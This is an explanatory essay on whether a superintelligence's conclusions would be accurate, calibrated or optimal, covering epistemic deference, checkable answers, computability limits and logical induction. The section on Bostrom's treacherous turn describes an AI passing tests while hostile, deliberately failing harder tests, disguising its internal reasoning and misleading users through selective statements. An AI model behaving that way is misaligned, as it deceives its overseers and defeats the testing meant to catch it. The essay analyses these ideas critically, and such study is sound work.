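# Would a superintelligence reach correct and optimal conclusions?

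## What superintelligence means, and what it is for a conclusion to be right

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have discussed the idea since the 1960s, and it underlies many of the hopes and fears about the technology. Whether such a system's conclusions would be true, and its plans the best available, is a separate question from whether it would outperform people. The answer depends first on what the definitions require.

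### The definitions in use

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". His 1997 definition takes the best human brains as the comparison and includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields (quoted by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala in a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research). Without the requirement of breadth, a pocket calculator would count as superintelligent, because, as Wilks (2019) pointed out in a lecture at Gresham College,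 computers have long outdone people in narrow domains from arithmetic to chess.

All of these compare a machine with people, so the choice of people matters. Beating the best individual physicist is a lower bar than beating physics as a profession. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, uses the higher bar. It defines "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) as one that exceeds large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. An ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and should work perhaps ten times faster. The report fixes a year because people perform better with better tools, and in the extreme case the experts could build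 an ASI and hand it the problem.

Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter test, under which a system counts as ASI once adding a large group of people makes virtually no difference to its performance. They set this test aside, but even it only compares the system alone with the system plus human helpers, and both could give the same wrong answer.

One well-known definition leaves people out. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a score for any agent whatever:

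$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, meaning a task together with the rewards it gives. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and the sum runs over every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so a task that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, plays excellent chess but gets a very low score because it can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter did not know how a human being would score, and wondered whether some learning algorithms might do better. AIXI, Hutter's uncomputable mathematical ideal of an agent, gets the highest possible score.

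This scale is absolute, but it measures average performance. A very high score implies good results in most simple environments and reasonable results in many complex ones, so an agent with such a score can still fail in particular cases. Genewein and colleagues note that even AIXI, which no agent outperforms on average, does not earn the highest reward in every environment. None of the other definitions entails omniscience either. Genewein and colleagues reject that reading of ASI outright, and list among its limits the speed of light, incomplete observation, and experiments that must be run in real time because nobody can simulate them well enough.

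### Accuracy, calibration, reliability and optimality

People who expect a superintelligence to be right may have any of four properties in mind. Accuracy is the share of a system's answers that are true. Calibration is the match between its stated confidence and how often it is right. For example, 80% of the claims to which a well-calibrated system assigns 80% confidence are true. Reliability means being right consistently across the questions people actually ask, including hard and unfamiliar ones. Optimality means choosing the best available option by a stated standard, not just a better option than people would choose.

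An invented test shows how far these can differ. Most of its 1,000 questions are standard factual ones, 100 are factual questions of an unfamiliar kind, such as questions about the side effects of a new class of drug, and another 100 ask for a delivery schedule. A schedule's score is the minimum possible cost divided by its own cost, so the cheapest possible schedule earns a full point and one that costs twice as much earns half a point. The column for people gives the best result anyone achieved on each row, so no single person's total can exceed 855.

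| Kind of question | Number | Best human result | System's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard factual questions | 800 | 720 | 784 |
| Questions about the new drugs | 100 | 55 | 60 |
| Delivery schedules | 100 | 80 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 855 | 939 |

The system beats every human on every row. On the standard questions, its confidence is 98% and it is right 98% of the time. On the drug questions, its confidence is 95% but it is right only 60% of the time, a gap of 35 points. The averages mostly obscure this gap, because over all 900 factual questions the system's mean confidence is 97.7% and its accuracy is 93.8%, a difference of about four points.

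That gap can do damage. Suppose a doctor acts on the system's answer about the drugs, and a right answer brings a benefit of 1 while a wrong one does harm of 10. With a 95% chance of being right, the expected result is +0.45, and treatment looks worthwhile. With the true 60% chance, it is −3.4. Under the principle of epistemic deference, one adopts the belief of whoever is more likely to be right. The doctor therefore still has reason to prefer the system's answer to a colleague's, but would be wrong to adopt the system's confidence as well.

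The shortfall is different for the schedules. If the system scores 0.95 on each, every schedule it produces costs about 5% more than the cheapest possible one. A delivery firm would welcome this, since the best human schedules cost 25% more than the minimum. But an argument that needs the system to find the best plan fails in all hundred cases.

Reliability depends on which questions a user asks. The total of 939 applies to this particular mix, but for a hospital that asks only about the new drugs, reliability is 60%. Genewein and colleagues think that real systems may well have such jagged profiles compared with human ability, even if intelligence by Legg and Hutter's measure rises smoothly with computing power.

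An agent can also be optimal and often wrong. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which is right half the time.

In another example from Legg and Hutter, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. Saying "Yes" wins the note and saying "No" loses it. Any intelligent player has settled on "Yes" by the thirteenth note, but at the thirteenth "Yes" the questioner shoots the player. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might have said "No" and lived. To Legg and Hutter, the intelligent action is the one a player should expect to succeed, given what the player knows. A conclusion can therefore be right in their sense even if it is disastrously wrong in the ordinary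 sense.

"The best option" has no meaning until someone has chosen a standard for comparing options. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) explains why choosing one is hard when the decision-maker does not know the true state of the world. Nearly everyone agrees on discarding an option if another is at least as good in every possible state and better in some. But there are several reasonable rules for choosing among the remaining options, and they can lead to different choices.

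Suppose a patient has one of two conditions that no test can tell apart. Drug A gives 12 healthy years if the patient has the first condition and none if they have the second. Drug B gives 4 years in either case. Drug C gives 9 years for the first condition and 2 for the second.

- A doctor who puts even odds on the two conditions and maximises the average chooses A, which averages 6 years against 5.5 for C and 4 for B.
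- A doctor who wants the worst case to be as good as possible (the maximin rule) chooses B.
- A doctor who wants to limit regret, meaning the shortfall from whichever drug would have been best, chooses C. Its shortfall is never more than 3 years, where A's can reach 4 and B's 8.

Decision theory, as Dominitz and Manski present it, does not treat any of these rules as more intelligent than the others. A superintelligence could do every calculation correctly, but someone would still have to choose the rule.

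### How small errors compound

The drug and schedule questions each called for one answer. Plans and long arguments take many steps, and high accuracy per step can be misleading. If every step must succeed, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the chance of success at one step raised to the power of the number of steps. A system with 99% accuracy per step completes a chain of twenty steps 82% of the time and a chain of a hundred steps 37% of the time. A person with 95% accuracy per step completes twenty steps 36% of the time and a hundred steps less than 1% of the time. The system is far better than the person but still fails most hundred-step tasks. It would need about 99.9% accuracy per step to complete a hundred steps nine times in ten.

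These figures depend heavily on their assumptions. If the system checks its work and repairs nine errors in ten, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% a step, and a chain of a hundred steps succeeds about 90% of the time. Errors may also cluster. If a misunderstanding spoils every step of one task in a hundred, and the other ninety-nine tasks contain no errors, accuracy per step is still 99%, and the whole chain also succeeds 99% of the time. But a second copy of the same system would probably share the misunderstanding and approve the faulty work. Plenty of good reasoning also doesn't form a chain, and a conclusion that rests on several separate lines of evidence can survive the loss of one.

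*From AGI to ASI* sets the bar for superintelligence at outperforming large human organisations on projects that take tens of thousands of people ten years. Such projects contain vastly more than a hundred steps, and organisations finish them because they test, review and start again. A system that reliably outperformed these organisations would presumably have to be at least as good at finding its own errors. That is a good reason not to apply the 37% figure to a superintelligence without further argument, but it does not guarantee that no errors remain.

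### What Bostrom means by intelligence

Much of the debate about superintelligence follows Bostrom's usage, which is narrower than the everyday sense of the word. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he defines intelligence roughly as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Means-ends reasoning is working out which steps would bring about a given end. His definition does not include good values or good sense about what to want.

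Bostrom illustrates the difference with a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a hedonist who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a future Tuesday. This man would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and claims only that such a man could be an impeccable planner and therefore highly intelligent.

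Bostrom's orthogonality thesis rests on the same separation. It holds that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent the agent is. So when a superintelligence in this sense reaches a correct conclusion, it is about what is true or what would work. Whether the goal is worth pursuing is a separate question. Bostrom adds in parentheses that an agent could be superintelligent without full instrumental rationality in every domain, so his concept allows for lapses even in planning.

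### Why a correct answer may not come

Some wrong answers are simple mistakes, which a more intelligent system should make less often. Others have causes that intelligence alone may not remove. Distinguishing the two kinds is important because they have different remedies.

Some questions have answers that cannot be computed. For example, no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever (the halting problem). Legg and Hutter's score cannot be computed exactly either, and they offer it as a definition without a practical test. Other problems are solvable in principle but would take more time or memory than anyone will ever have. The prospects are better for these problems because approximate solutions often perform well with far fewer resources than the worst case requires, as Genewein and colleagues note.

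In other cases the evidence does not settle the question. If a patient took treatment B, nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared on A. Dominitz and Manski study such gaps, which econometricians call identification problems and which do not shrink as the sample grows. Their everyday example is survey nonresponse. The main household survey behind US employment figures had a response rate of 67.1% in July 2025. Surveying ten times as many households at the same response rate would still leave about a third of the answers missing. Only a different kind of data or an assumption about the people who did not respond can fill the gap, and a conclusion that depends on such an assumption is no more credible than the assumption itself.

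Finally, some questions may have no single correct answer. The choice between drugs A, B and C has none until someone settles on a rule, and the same may be true of some moral disputes. In *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (2006), Bostrom wrote that "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit", a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking. Philosophers still dispute how far ethics is a cognitive pursuit.

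Practical questions tend to involve all of this. Whether a city should build a flood barrier depends on simulations that may take too much computing power to run in full, on how past storms would have gone with a barrier in place, and on how much today's taxpayers owe the people who will live there in 2100. More computing power would help with the simulations.

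## Bostrom's argument for deferring to a superintelligence

Suppose a superintelligence advised the city to build its flood barrier, and the city's own engineers disagreed. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains a general argument for siding with the machine, which he calls the principle of epistemic deference. He states it briefly in chapter 13, and it breaks down into three steps:

1. A future superintelligence would be in a better position than people to find out what is true.
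2. Its beliefs are therefore more likely than ours to be true, "probably, on most topics".
3. People should therefore defer to its opinion whenever feasible.

Bostrom uses the principle to support what he calls indirect normativity, which means giving an AI a procedure for working out what to value instead of a fixed list of values. He thinks people's present views about what is good probably contain serious mistakes, and a system that reasons better than its designers may avoid errors that they cannot see.

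The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, has a short reference entry, *Principle of epistemic deference*, that gives a stronger version. It describes the principle as a heuristic but omits Bostrom's qualifier "probably, on most topics". Read literally, this version fails if people do better than a superintelligence on even one subject. Bostrom's wording allows for such subjects but includes no way to identify them.

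### Why a digital mind might have the better view

The claim that a superintelligence would be in a better position to judge than people are rests largely on differences between computers and brains. Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of digital minds that increase with computing power. Today's language models can read several books in seconds, and more hardware lets a system reason faster or follow more lines of reasoning at once. Its working memory can be far larger than a person's. Engineers can also copy a system exactly, including everything it has learned, and the copies can share what they learn afterwards.

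A doctor who sees a rare disease can describe it in a journal, but colleagues learn from the article only if they read it. If a thousand copies of a diagnostic system each saw different patients, every copy could learn from every case. Identical copies could even do this without words, by exchanging the numerical changes that learning makes to their internal settings.

Researchers miss findings in neighbouring fields because nobody has time to read everything, and they forget much of what they do read. A system that has read all the relevant work and can recall it while reasoning ought to make fewer mistakes from these causes.

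Other causes of error would remain. Thinking faster would not shorten a ten-year drug trial. Adding copies of a system also improves accuracy less than adding the same number of independent judges. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 98% of the time. If 101 copies of one system are each right 60% of the time but all make the same mistakes, their majority vote is also right 60% of the time.

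Pooled experience can also be misleading. Genewein and colleagues caution that observing other people's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make one's own. For example, if doctors gave a strong drug mainly to their sickest patients, the records would show many deaths among those who took it, even if the drug saved lives. A thousand copies of an AI that shared these records could all wrongly conclude that the drug was harmful.

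Genewein and colleagues also report a more basic doubt, raised by the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence. People can process far more information than they can take in or pass on, and Lawrence argues that this bottleneck forces them to form deep internal models of the world and of each other. Machines exchange data so quickly that they may never need such models, or may form very different ones. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human data seems to give machines some grasp of human abstractions, but they leave open whether that is enough.

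The argument that a superintelligence is better placed to judge is therefore strong where people make mistakes because they lack time or memory, or haven't read enough. It is weaker where evidence is missing or misleading, because extra capacity helps less when there is little good evidence to reason from.

### What follows from being right more often

A superintelligence's conclusions could be "more likely than ours" to be correct and still usually be wrong. Suppose people's forecasts about the world a century from now come true 5% of the time and a superintelligence's come true 15% of the time. Anyone who has to pick one forecast should pick the superintelligence's. But a government that based all its plans on that forecast would be planning for the wrong future 85% of the time. It would do better to choose policies that work tolerably under many different futures.

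Whether to defer also depends on whose beliefs count as "ours". A system could be more accurate about vaccines than the general public but less accurate than the best immunologists, in which case the public might have reason to defer to it but those immunologists would not.

A superintelligence that is more likely than people to be right "on most topics" could still be less likely to be right on some. For example, a system might answer 950 of 1,000 questions correctly overall but get only 40% right on 50 unusual ones, such as questions about patients with several rare conditions at once. People might get 70% of those 50 right and 80% of the other 950.

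| Policy | Correct on the 950 ordinary questions | Correct on the 50 unusual ones | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never defer | 760 | 35 | 795 |
| Always defer | 930 | 20 | 950 |
| Defer except on the unusual questions | 930 | 35 | 965 |

If all errors are equally harmful and nobody can recognise the unusual questions in advance, always deferring is the best available policy, and Bostrom's principle is good advice. But if an error on an unusual question does more than a little over 11 times as much harm as an ordinary error, never deferring is better than always deferring. At 20 times the harm, for example, always deferring does 620 units of harm (20 ordinary errors plus 30 serious ones) and never deferring does 490. Deferring selectively does only 320, but it requires someone to recognise the unusual questions in advance.

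An overall score of 95% would not reveal the system's weak areas. Users would need separate records for each type of question, with people and the system answering the same questions. The system might point out its weak areas itself, but only if its confidence drops where its accuracy does. In the earlier example of the new drugs, its confidence barely dropped.

Deference can also erode the skill that makes exceptions to it useful. Aristotle thought people acquire practical judgement through practice, and doctors presumably learn diagnosis the same way. If they stop diagnosing ordinary cases, their accuracy on unusual ones may fall from 70% towards the machine's 40%. If it fell that far, the hospital would gain nothing by consulting them. A hospital could guard against this by having doctors record their own diagnosis before they see the system's, though this would take extra time.

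### When to adopt an expert's probability

Philosophers have a more exact way to describe deference. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga discusses what it is to treat someone as an expert. For a claim H, the rule is

$$P(H \mid \text{the expert's probability for } H \text{ is } x) = x$$

If you learn that the expert's probability for H is x, your probability for H should also be x. If you treat a weather forecaster as an expert about rain and learn that she gives it a 70% chance, you give it 70% as well.

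The rule fails when you know something relevant that the expert does not. Suppose a system that has read a patient's file estimates a 10% chance that the patient is allergic to a drug. The patient's mother remembers a childhood reaction to a related drug, which never got into the file. If such reactions are nine times as common among people with the allergy as among people without it, the odds of an allergy rise from 1:9 to 1:1, and the mother should put the probability at 50%.

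For such cases, Elga proposes treating the adviser as what he calls a guru, which roughly means believing what you expect the adviser would believe given your extra evidence. The mother can tell the system about the reaction and ask again. She then defers to its judgement without assuming that it has all the facts. This works less well for evidence that is hard to put into words, such as an experienced nurse's impression that a patient looks worse than yesterday.

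Poor calibration is another reason to depart from the rule. Someone who knows the system's record on the new drugs should assign a probability of 60% when the system states 95%. The rule also covers only a single expert, so it does not determine what to do when two superintelligences disagree. If one gives the flood barrier a 90% chance of working and the other gives it 60%, nobody can adopt both numbers.

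Even when the system is far more accurate than you, your own opinion may still be useful evidence. Suppose you start with even odds on a yes-or-no question, the system is right 90% of the time, you are right 70% of the time, and your errors are independent of the system's. The system's answer is then about 95% likely to be right if you agree with it, and about 79% likely if you disagree. When you disagree, you should still side with the system, but with less confidence than if you had ignored your own view. This adjustment disappears if the system has already taken your reasoning into account, as it might after reading everything you have read. A superintelligence would often have done so, which makes the argument for full deference stronger than it is with a human specialist.

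### Beliefs and statements

Elga's rule concerns the expert's actual probability, and Bostrom's principle concerns the superintelligence's beliefs. Users would see neither. They would see what the system states, and its statements match its beliefs only if it is honest and expresses itself clearly. ("Belief" here means whatever internal estimate guides the system's actions. Nothing in the argument requires the system to be conscious.)

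Suppose a system's beliefs about a set of yes-or-no questions are right 99% of the time. It states what it believes on nine questions in ten, but on the tenth it has some reason to mislead and states the opposite. Its statements are then right about 89% of the time. A person who is right 92% of the time would do better to ignore them, even though the system's beliefs are more accurate than the person's. Greater intelligence would barely help, because even if the system's beliefs were always right, its statements would be right only 90% of the time.

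A system can also mislead without stating anything false. A system with the goal of getting the flood barrier built could accurately tell the council about every storm that a barrier would have stopped and leave out the cost of maintenance. Deferring to a system therefore requires some assurance about both what it says and what it leaves out, and the accuracy of its beliefs does not provide that assurance.

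### Answers that are easier to check than to find

People do not need to trust a system's honesty when they can check its answer, and some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Someone looking for the factors of 64,326,037 by trying the prime numbers in order needs a thousand divisions to find one. Someone told that the factors are 7,919 and 8,123 can confirm it with one multiplication, regardless of where the answer came from.

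Formal proofs have the same advantage on a larger scale. In a language such as Lean, a mathematician or an AI writes a proof in enough detail that a fairly simple program can check every step. Genewein and colleagues mention a batch of hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts from OpenAI, many of them formalised in Lean. Readers can rely on the program to check the formalised proofs, but a person still has to confirm that each formal statement expresses the intended theorem, since a valid proof of the wrong theorem would also pass. A mathematician has to read the manuscripts that have no formal version, which takes far longer.

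People can partly check the devices and software a superintelligence designs. If it designs a battery, engineers can build one and measure how much charge it holds without understanding why the design works. But a month of tests will not reveal a fault that appears after ten years. Software can pass thousands of tests and still contain a hidden way for an attacker to get in. Tests show only that the product worked under the conditions tested, so people still have to trust the designer about how it will behave under other conditions.

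A forecast for 2126 is harder to check, because the result arrives too late to be useful. Scoring the system on thousands of one-year forecasts would provide only limited evidence about its century-long ones, because a century allows for inventions, wars and changes in values that one-year questions barely touch. People could also check the long forecasts for consistency, though a forecast can pass every such check and still be false. For example, if the system gives a 30% chance that a country will become a republic and a 20% chance that it will become a republic or a federation, at least one figure is wrong.

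Even waiting would not show whether a philosophical thesis is correct, because no measurement settles questions such as whether it is worse to let one person suffer greatly or a million people suffer slightly. Readers can help check the thesis by examining the system's arguments for gaps. But philosophers often disagree about whether an argument succeeds even after decades of examining it, and a superintelligence might be able to make a bad argument look good to all of them.

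This is a difficulty for Bostrom's intended use of his principle. Where people can easily check an answer, they have little need of the principle, because the check gives them a reason to accept the answer. The principle matters most where they can't check, such as when deciding what an AI should value. A defender can reply that a long record of correct answers to checkable questions is evidence about the others, and that people come to trust surgeons and accountants in this way. This inference depends on the assumption that the system behaves the same way when nobody can check its answers.

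### Danaher's comparison with sceptical theism

Bostrom himself gives a reason to doubt that assumption. He describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with goals hostile to people behaves well while it is weak, because that is the best way to be given freedom and power. It acts on its real goals only once nobody can stop it.

Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), compares this idea with a move in the philosophy of religion. One argument against the existence of God starts from suffering that appears to serve no purpose. In William Rowe's example, a deer suffers unseen in a forest fire. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow this only if some greater good required it. No such good is apparent, so probably there is none, and this counts as evidence against God. Sceptical theists reject the step from "no such good is apparent" to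 "probably there is none". They argue that people know only some of the goods there are and have no reason to think these are representative of the rest, so God might have reasons beyond human understanding.

Some argue that engineers should keep a new AI system in a sealed, simulated environment, test it repeatedly, and release it once it has proved benevolent. Bostrom objects that a system can appear benevolent without being so. It might recognise the tests and behave well during them. It might fail the harder ones on purpose to seem weaker than it is. If programmers inspect its internal workings, it might adjust its thinking to look innocent. It might even accept being shut down because it expects the programmers to build a successor with similar goals. On this view, almost any observation is compatible with hostile intentions.

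Danaher acknowledges that the two cases differ in some respects. God is supposed to be maximally intelligent and powerful, while a superintelligence is only far more intelligent than people. The theist explains away apparent evil, and Bostrom explains away apparent good. God is also supposed to have created everything, so the whole world is evidence about his intentions, whereas tests in a sealed environment show only a small part of an AI's conduct. Danaher notes that this last difference may justify more suspicion of the AI than of God.

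Critics of sceptical theism say that it has unacceptable implications for moral decisions. If suffering may always serve a good that people cannot detect, a sceptical theist who finds a badly injured child tied to a tree has no confident basis for deciding whether to help. Danaher also cites Erik Wielenberg's objection that if God's reasons may be beyond us, we cannot tell whether God is lying to us. The same problem would arise in deferring to a superintelligence, because anyone who thinks its purposes may be incomprehensible has to allow that they may include deceiving its users.

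Danaher sees two possible consequences of Bostrom's position. The first is that the treacherous turn leads to absurdity. If an AI can hide its abilities, then Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson (his examples from 2015) may already be dangerous and waiting to act. Danaher compares this with David Hume's point that past sunrises do not prove that the sun will rise tomorrow, which people accept as logic but rightly ignore in daily life. The second is that Bostrom is right but has not gone far enough. In that case, people should shut down all AI research and hope that no existing system has already made the turn. Apparent benefits would offer little reassurance, since a system that helps people for a few years may still harm them in the long run. Danaher does not choose between the two, but concludes that the debate needs a standard for deciding which possibilities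 to take seriously.

A defender of Bostrom can supply part of that standard by asking how likely a hostile system would be to pass the tests. Suppose engineers initially think a system has a 50% chance of being friendly, and that a friendly system always passes. A hostile system too crude to recognise a test might pass 10% of the time, in which case a pass raises the probability that the system is friendly to 91%. A hostile system that could recognise the tests and act friendly might pass 95% of the time, in which case a pass raises the probability only to 51%. More tests of the same kind would add little, because a system that recognises one would probably recognise the others.

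According to this reply, the treacherous turn gives reason to doubt tests of strategic systems, but not ordinary testing. People had little reason to suspect a 2015 self-driving car, built for one task, of long-term planning. The comparison with Hume is also much weaker, because the sun does not behave differently once people rely on it.

The reply requires engineers to know roughly when a system becomes capable of strategic deception, but a system that hides its abilities would hide this too. Bostrom allows that there may be a brief moment after a system first thinks of deceiving people and before it hides that thought, but engineers would have to be looking for it at the right time. Evidence from before that moment is more trustworthy than evidence from after it. Answers that people can check for themselves are also more trustworthy, because a valid proof from a hostile system is still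 valid, though the system may have chosen which theorems to prove.

Bostrom can consistently recommend deference and warn of a treacherous turn, because a superintelligence could have excellent beliefs about nearly everything and still be hostile. But before acting on the principle of epistemic deference, people would need independent grounds for thinking that the system reports its beliefs honestly. Asking it would not provide those grounds, since an honest system and a deceptive one would give the same answer.

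## Limits set by logic and computation

Even a superintelligence could not correctly answer every clear question that has a definite answer. Logicians proved this in the 1930s for any reasoner that works by running a program, however fast or intelligent it is. Other questions have answers that a program could find, but only with more computing than the physical world allows. Both limits restrict a system that has to be certain or optimal much more than one that only has to be very good.

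### The halting problem

Many hard mathematical questions can be restated as whether a particular program eventually halts or runs forever. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can check these even numbers in order and halt at the first exception, so the conjecture is true if and only if the program never halts. A system that could determine whether any given program halts would settle Goldbach's conjecture and many others.

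No such system can exist, by an argument that goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. Suppose there were one, and call it A. A programmer could then write a program D that works in two steps:

1. D runs A on D's own code, to find out whether D will halt.
2. D does the opposite. If A's answer is "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs for ever", D stops.

A is wrong either way. The argument doesn't depend on how A works, so a more intelligent system would fail in the same way on a program that called that system instead of A.

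The theorem rules out a single method that can determine whether every program halts, but it doesn't prevent us from settling the question for any particular program. Consider a program that searches for exceptions to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. For more than 160 years, nobody could say whether it would halt. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude model. Specialists in the proof language Lean certified it a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof means that the search program never halts.

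### Why an accurate system must sometimes abstain

A system can avoid making a mistake about D by answering "don't know". Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, worked out what this costs. They use three definitions:

- An *accurate* system never makes a false claim. It either answers correctly or abstains. This is far stricter than accuracy as a share of true answers.
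- A group of people *trusts* a system if everyone in it assumes that the system is accurate. Their grounds may be proofs, tests or both.
- A *human-level* system can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. If the system uses randomness, any chance above zero of solving the problem is enough.

Their theorem is that no system can have all three properties. The proof uses a variant of D, called G, which runs the system on G's own code. G loops forever if the output is "halts" and stops at once otherwise.

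Suppose the system is accurate and always finishes its work. When asked whether G halts, it cannot output "halts", because G would then loop and the output would be false. So it outputs something else, and G halts. Anyone who trusts the system can follow these steps to a short proof that G halts. The system can never give that answer, so it is not human-level. The full proof also covers systems that use randomness or sometimes fail to finish. In that version, the program inspects a record of the system's run instead of running the system.

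Panigrahy and Sharan use the same method to construct, for any number T, a program that provably does not halt within T steps. An accurate system must abstain on this program unless it runs for nearly T steps itself. If T is a trillion, people who trust the system can show in a few lines that the program won't halt within that limit, while the system needs about a trillion steps to reach the same answer. The problem remains even if small errors are allowed. Suppose a system must either abstain or answer "halts" with a probability within 0.25 of the program's actual probability of halting. Then the system always abstains on some program that halts with a probability of at least 99%.

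These limits do not show that people reason better than machines. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued for a similar conclusion from Gödel's theorems, but Panigrahy and Sharan distance themselves from that argument. A common objection is that people cannot be certain that their own reasoning is sound either.

G is a poor test of intelligence, for the same reason that the sentence "Anna will never assert this sentence" would be a poor test of Anna's. If Anna asserts it, it becomes false, however intelligent she is, because it is about her. Everyone else can truthfully assert it, just as a second AI that trusted the first could correctly report that G halts.

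The human proof about G also assumes that the system is accurate, which people may not have proved. If they trust the system because it has passed a million tests, their conclusion about G is no more certain than the inference from those tests.

The theorem is therefore a weak argument against the possibility of superintelligence. A superintelligence has to surpass people in virtually all domains, so it could still fail on programs designed to contradict it. A system that errs once in a billion answers is not accurate in the strict sense, so the theorem does not apply to it. Panigrahy and Sharan describe the result as worst-case and accept that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Engineers could train a new version to handle G, though a program that consulted the new version would then defeat that version. The theorem rules out only a system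 that never errs, that people can rely on never to err, and that can do everything people can do.

### What a reasoner can prove about itself

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 concern formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules precise enough for a program to check every proof. The first theorem states that in any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, some arithmetical statements can be neither proved nor disproved.

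The halting problem shows why. Suppose a consistent formal system could prove that a program never halts whenever that is true. One could then find out whether any given program halts by running it while searching through all possible proofs. Eventually, either the program would stop or a proof that it never halts would turn up. That would be a general method for deciding whether programs halt, and no such method exists. So some programs never halt even though the system cannot prove it.

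Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem generalises this result. For any statement S, a system that can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true" can also prove S. The system can therefore establish that its proofs of S are reliable only when it can prove S anyway.

For example, let S be "0 = 1". A consistent system cannot prove this, so by Löb's theorem it also cannot prove "if 0 = 1 is provable here, then 0 = 1". Since 0 does not equal 1, that sentence is equivalent to "0 = 1 is not provable here", which means that the system is consistent.

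In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed several dozen theorems of this kind. They concluded that the limits on deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security, but also found that some of the theorems are too specific, or depend too much on unstated assumptions, to apply widely.

A system's proof of its own soundness would not be very reassuring in any case, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent. Outside checks are more informative. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis fills 17 million lines of Lean code. Mint reports that the Lean specialists ran it through several independent checking programs, so nobody had to assume that Claude reasons soundly. Two of these programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

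Outside checks do not remove every assumption. A formal system can often prove that a weaker one is consistent, but it needs stronger axioms, whose consistency is then also in question. At some point people have to accept axioms without proof. Mathematicians have always worked this way and have rarely had to withdraw a result because their axioms turned out to be inconsistent. A superintelligence also could not be certain of its axioms, but it could still be extremely reliable.

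In chaotic systems, small errors grow so quickly that forecasts become useless after a certain time, called the prediction horizon. In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) argues that no agent that runs on a computer can verify its own maximal horizon in every such system. The agent would have to show that its forecasts stay within a set tolerance from every possible starting point, and according to Ganguly, the halting problem and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem both rule this out.

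The paper is a short preprint that only sketches a proof, and it asserts the link to the halting problem without constructing it. Even if the claim is correct, it concerns verification in every possible system. An agent might still estimate its horizon for one system by comparing its past forecasts with what happened, as weather forecasters do.

### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

A reasoner that cannot prove or disprove a statement can still estimate how likely it is to be true. Ordinary probability theory is poorly suited to this, because it assigns a probability of 1 to every provable statement, even if nobody has found the proof. For example, mathematics determines the digit in the 10^100th decimal place of π, so the standard rules give one digit a probability of 1 and the others 0. For anyone who cannot calculate the digit, it is more sensible to give each one a probability of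 10%.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrrabrant and colleagues, describes what sensible probabilities would be in such cases. It treats probabilities as prices in a betting market. A ticket pays $1 if a given mathematical statement is true, and each day the reasoner sets a price for every ticket. A price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. A separate process gradually works through all possible proofs, which settles some of the bets. The reasoner's probabilities count as sensible if no betting strategy that a reasonably fast program could carry out can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

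Suppose the reasoner will always pay 20 cents for a ticket that pays out $1 if a particular digit of π is 7. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who kept selling it these tickets would make about 10 cents on each, without limit. If no fast strategy can predict the digits any better, the reasoner has to lower its price towards 10 cents to pass the test. It must also learn from patterns, so if every statement in an easily recognised series is provable, its price for new ones has to approach $1 even before it has seen their proofs.

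Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that passes this test. Its probabilities approach 1 for provable statements and 0 for disprovable ones, and they settle in between for statements that can be neither proved nor disproved. It also comes to assign a probability near 1 to the claim that its axioms lead to no contradiction in any proof up to a given length, and that length can grow very quickly over time. So a reasoner can have good reason to be confident in its own consistency even though it cannot prove it.

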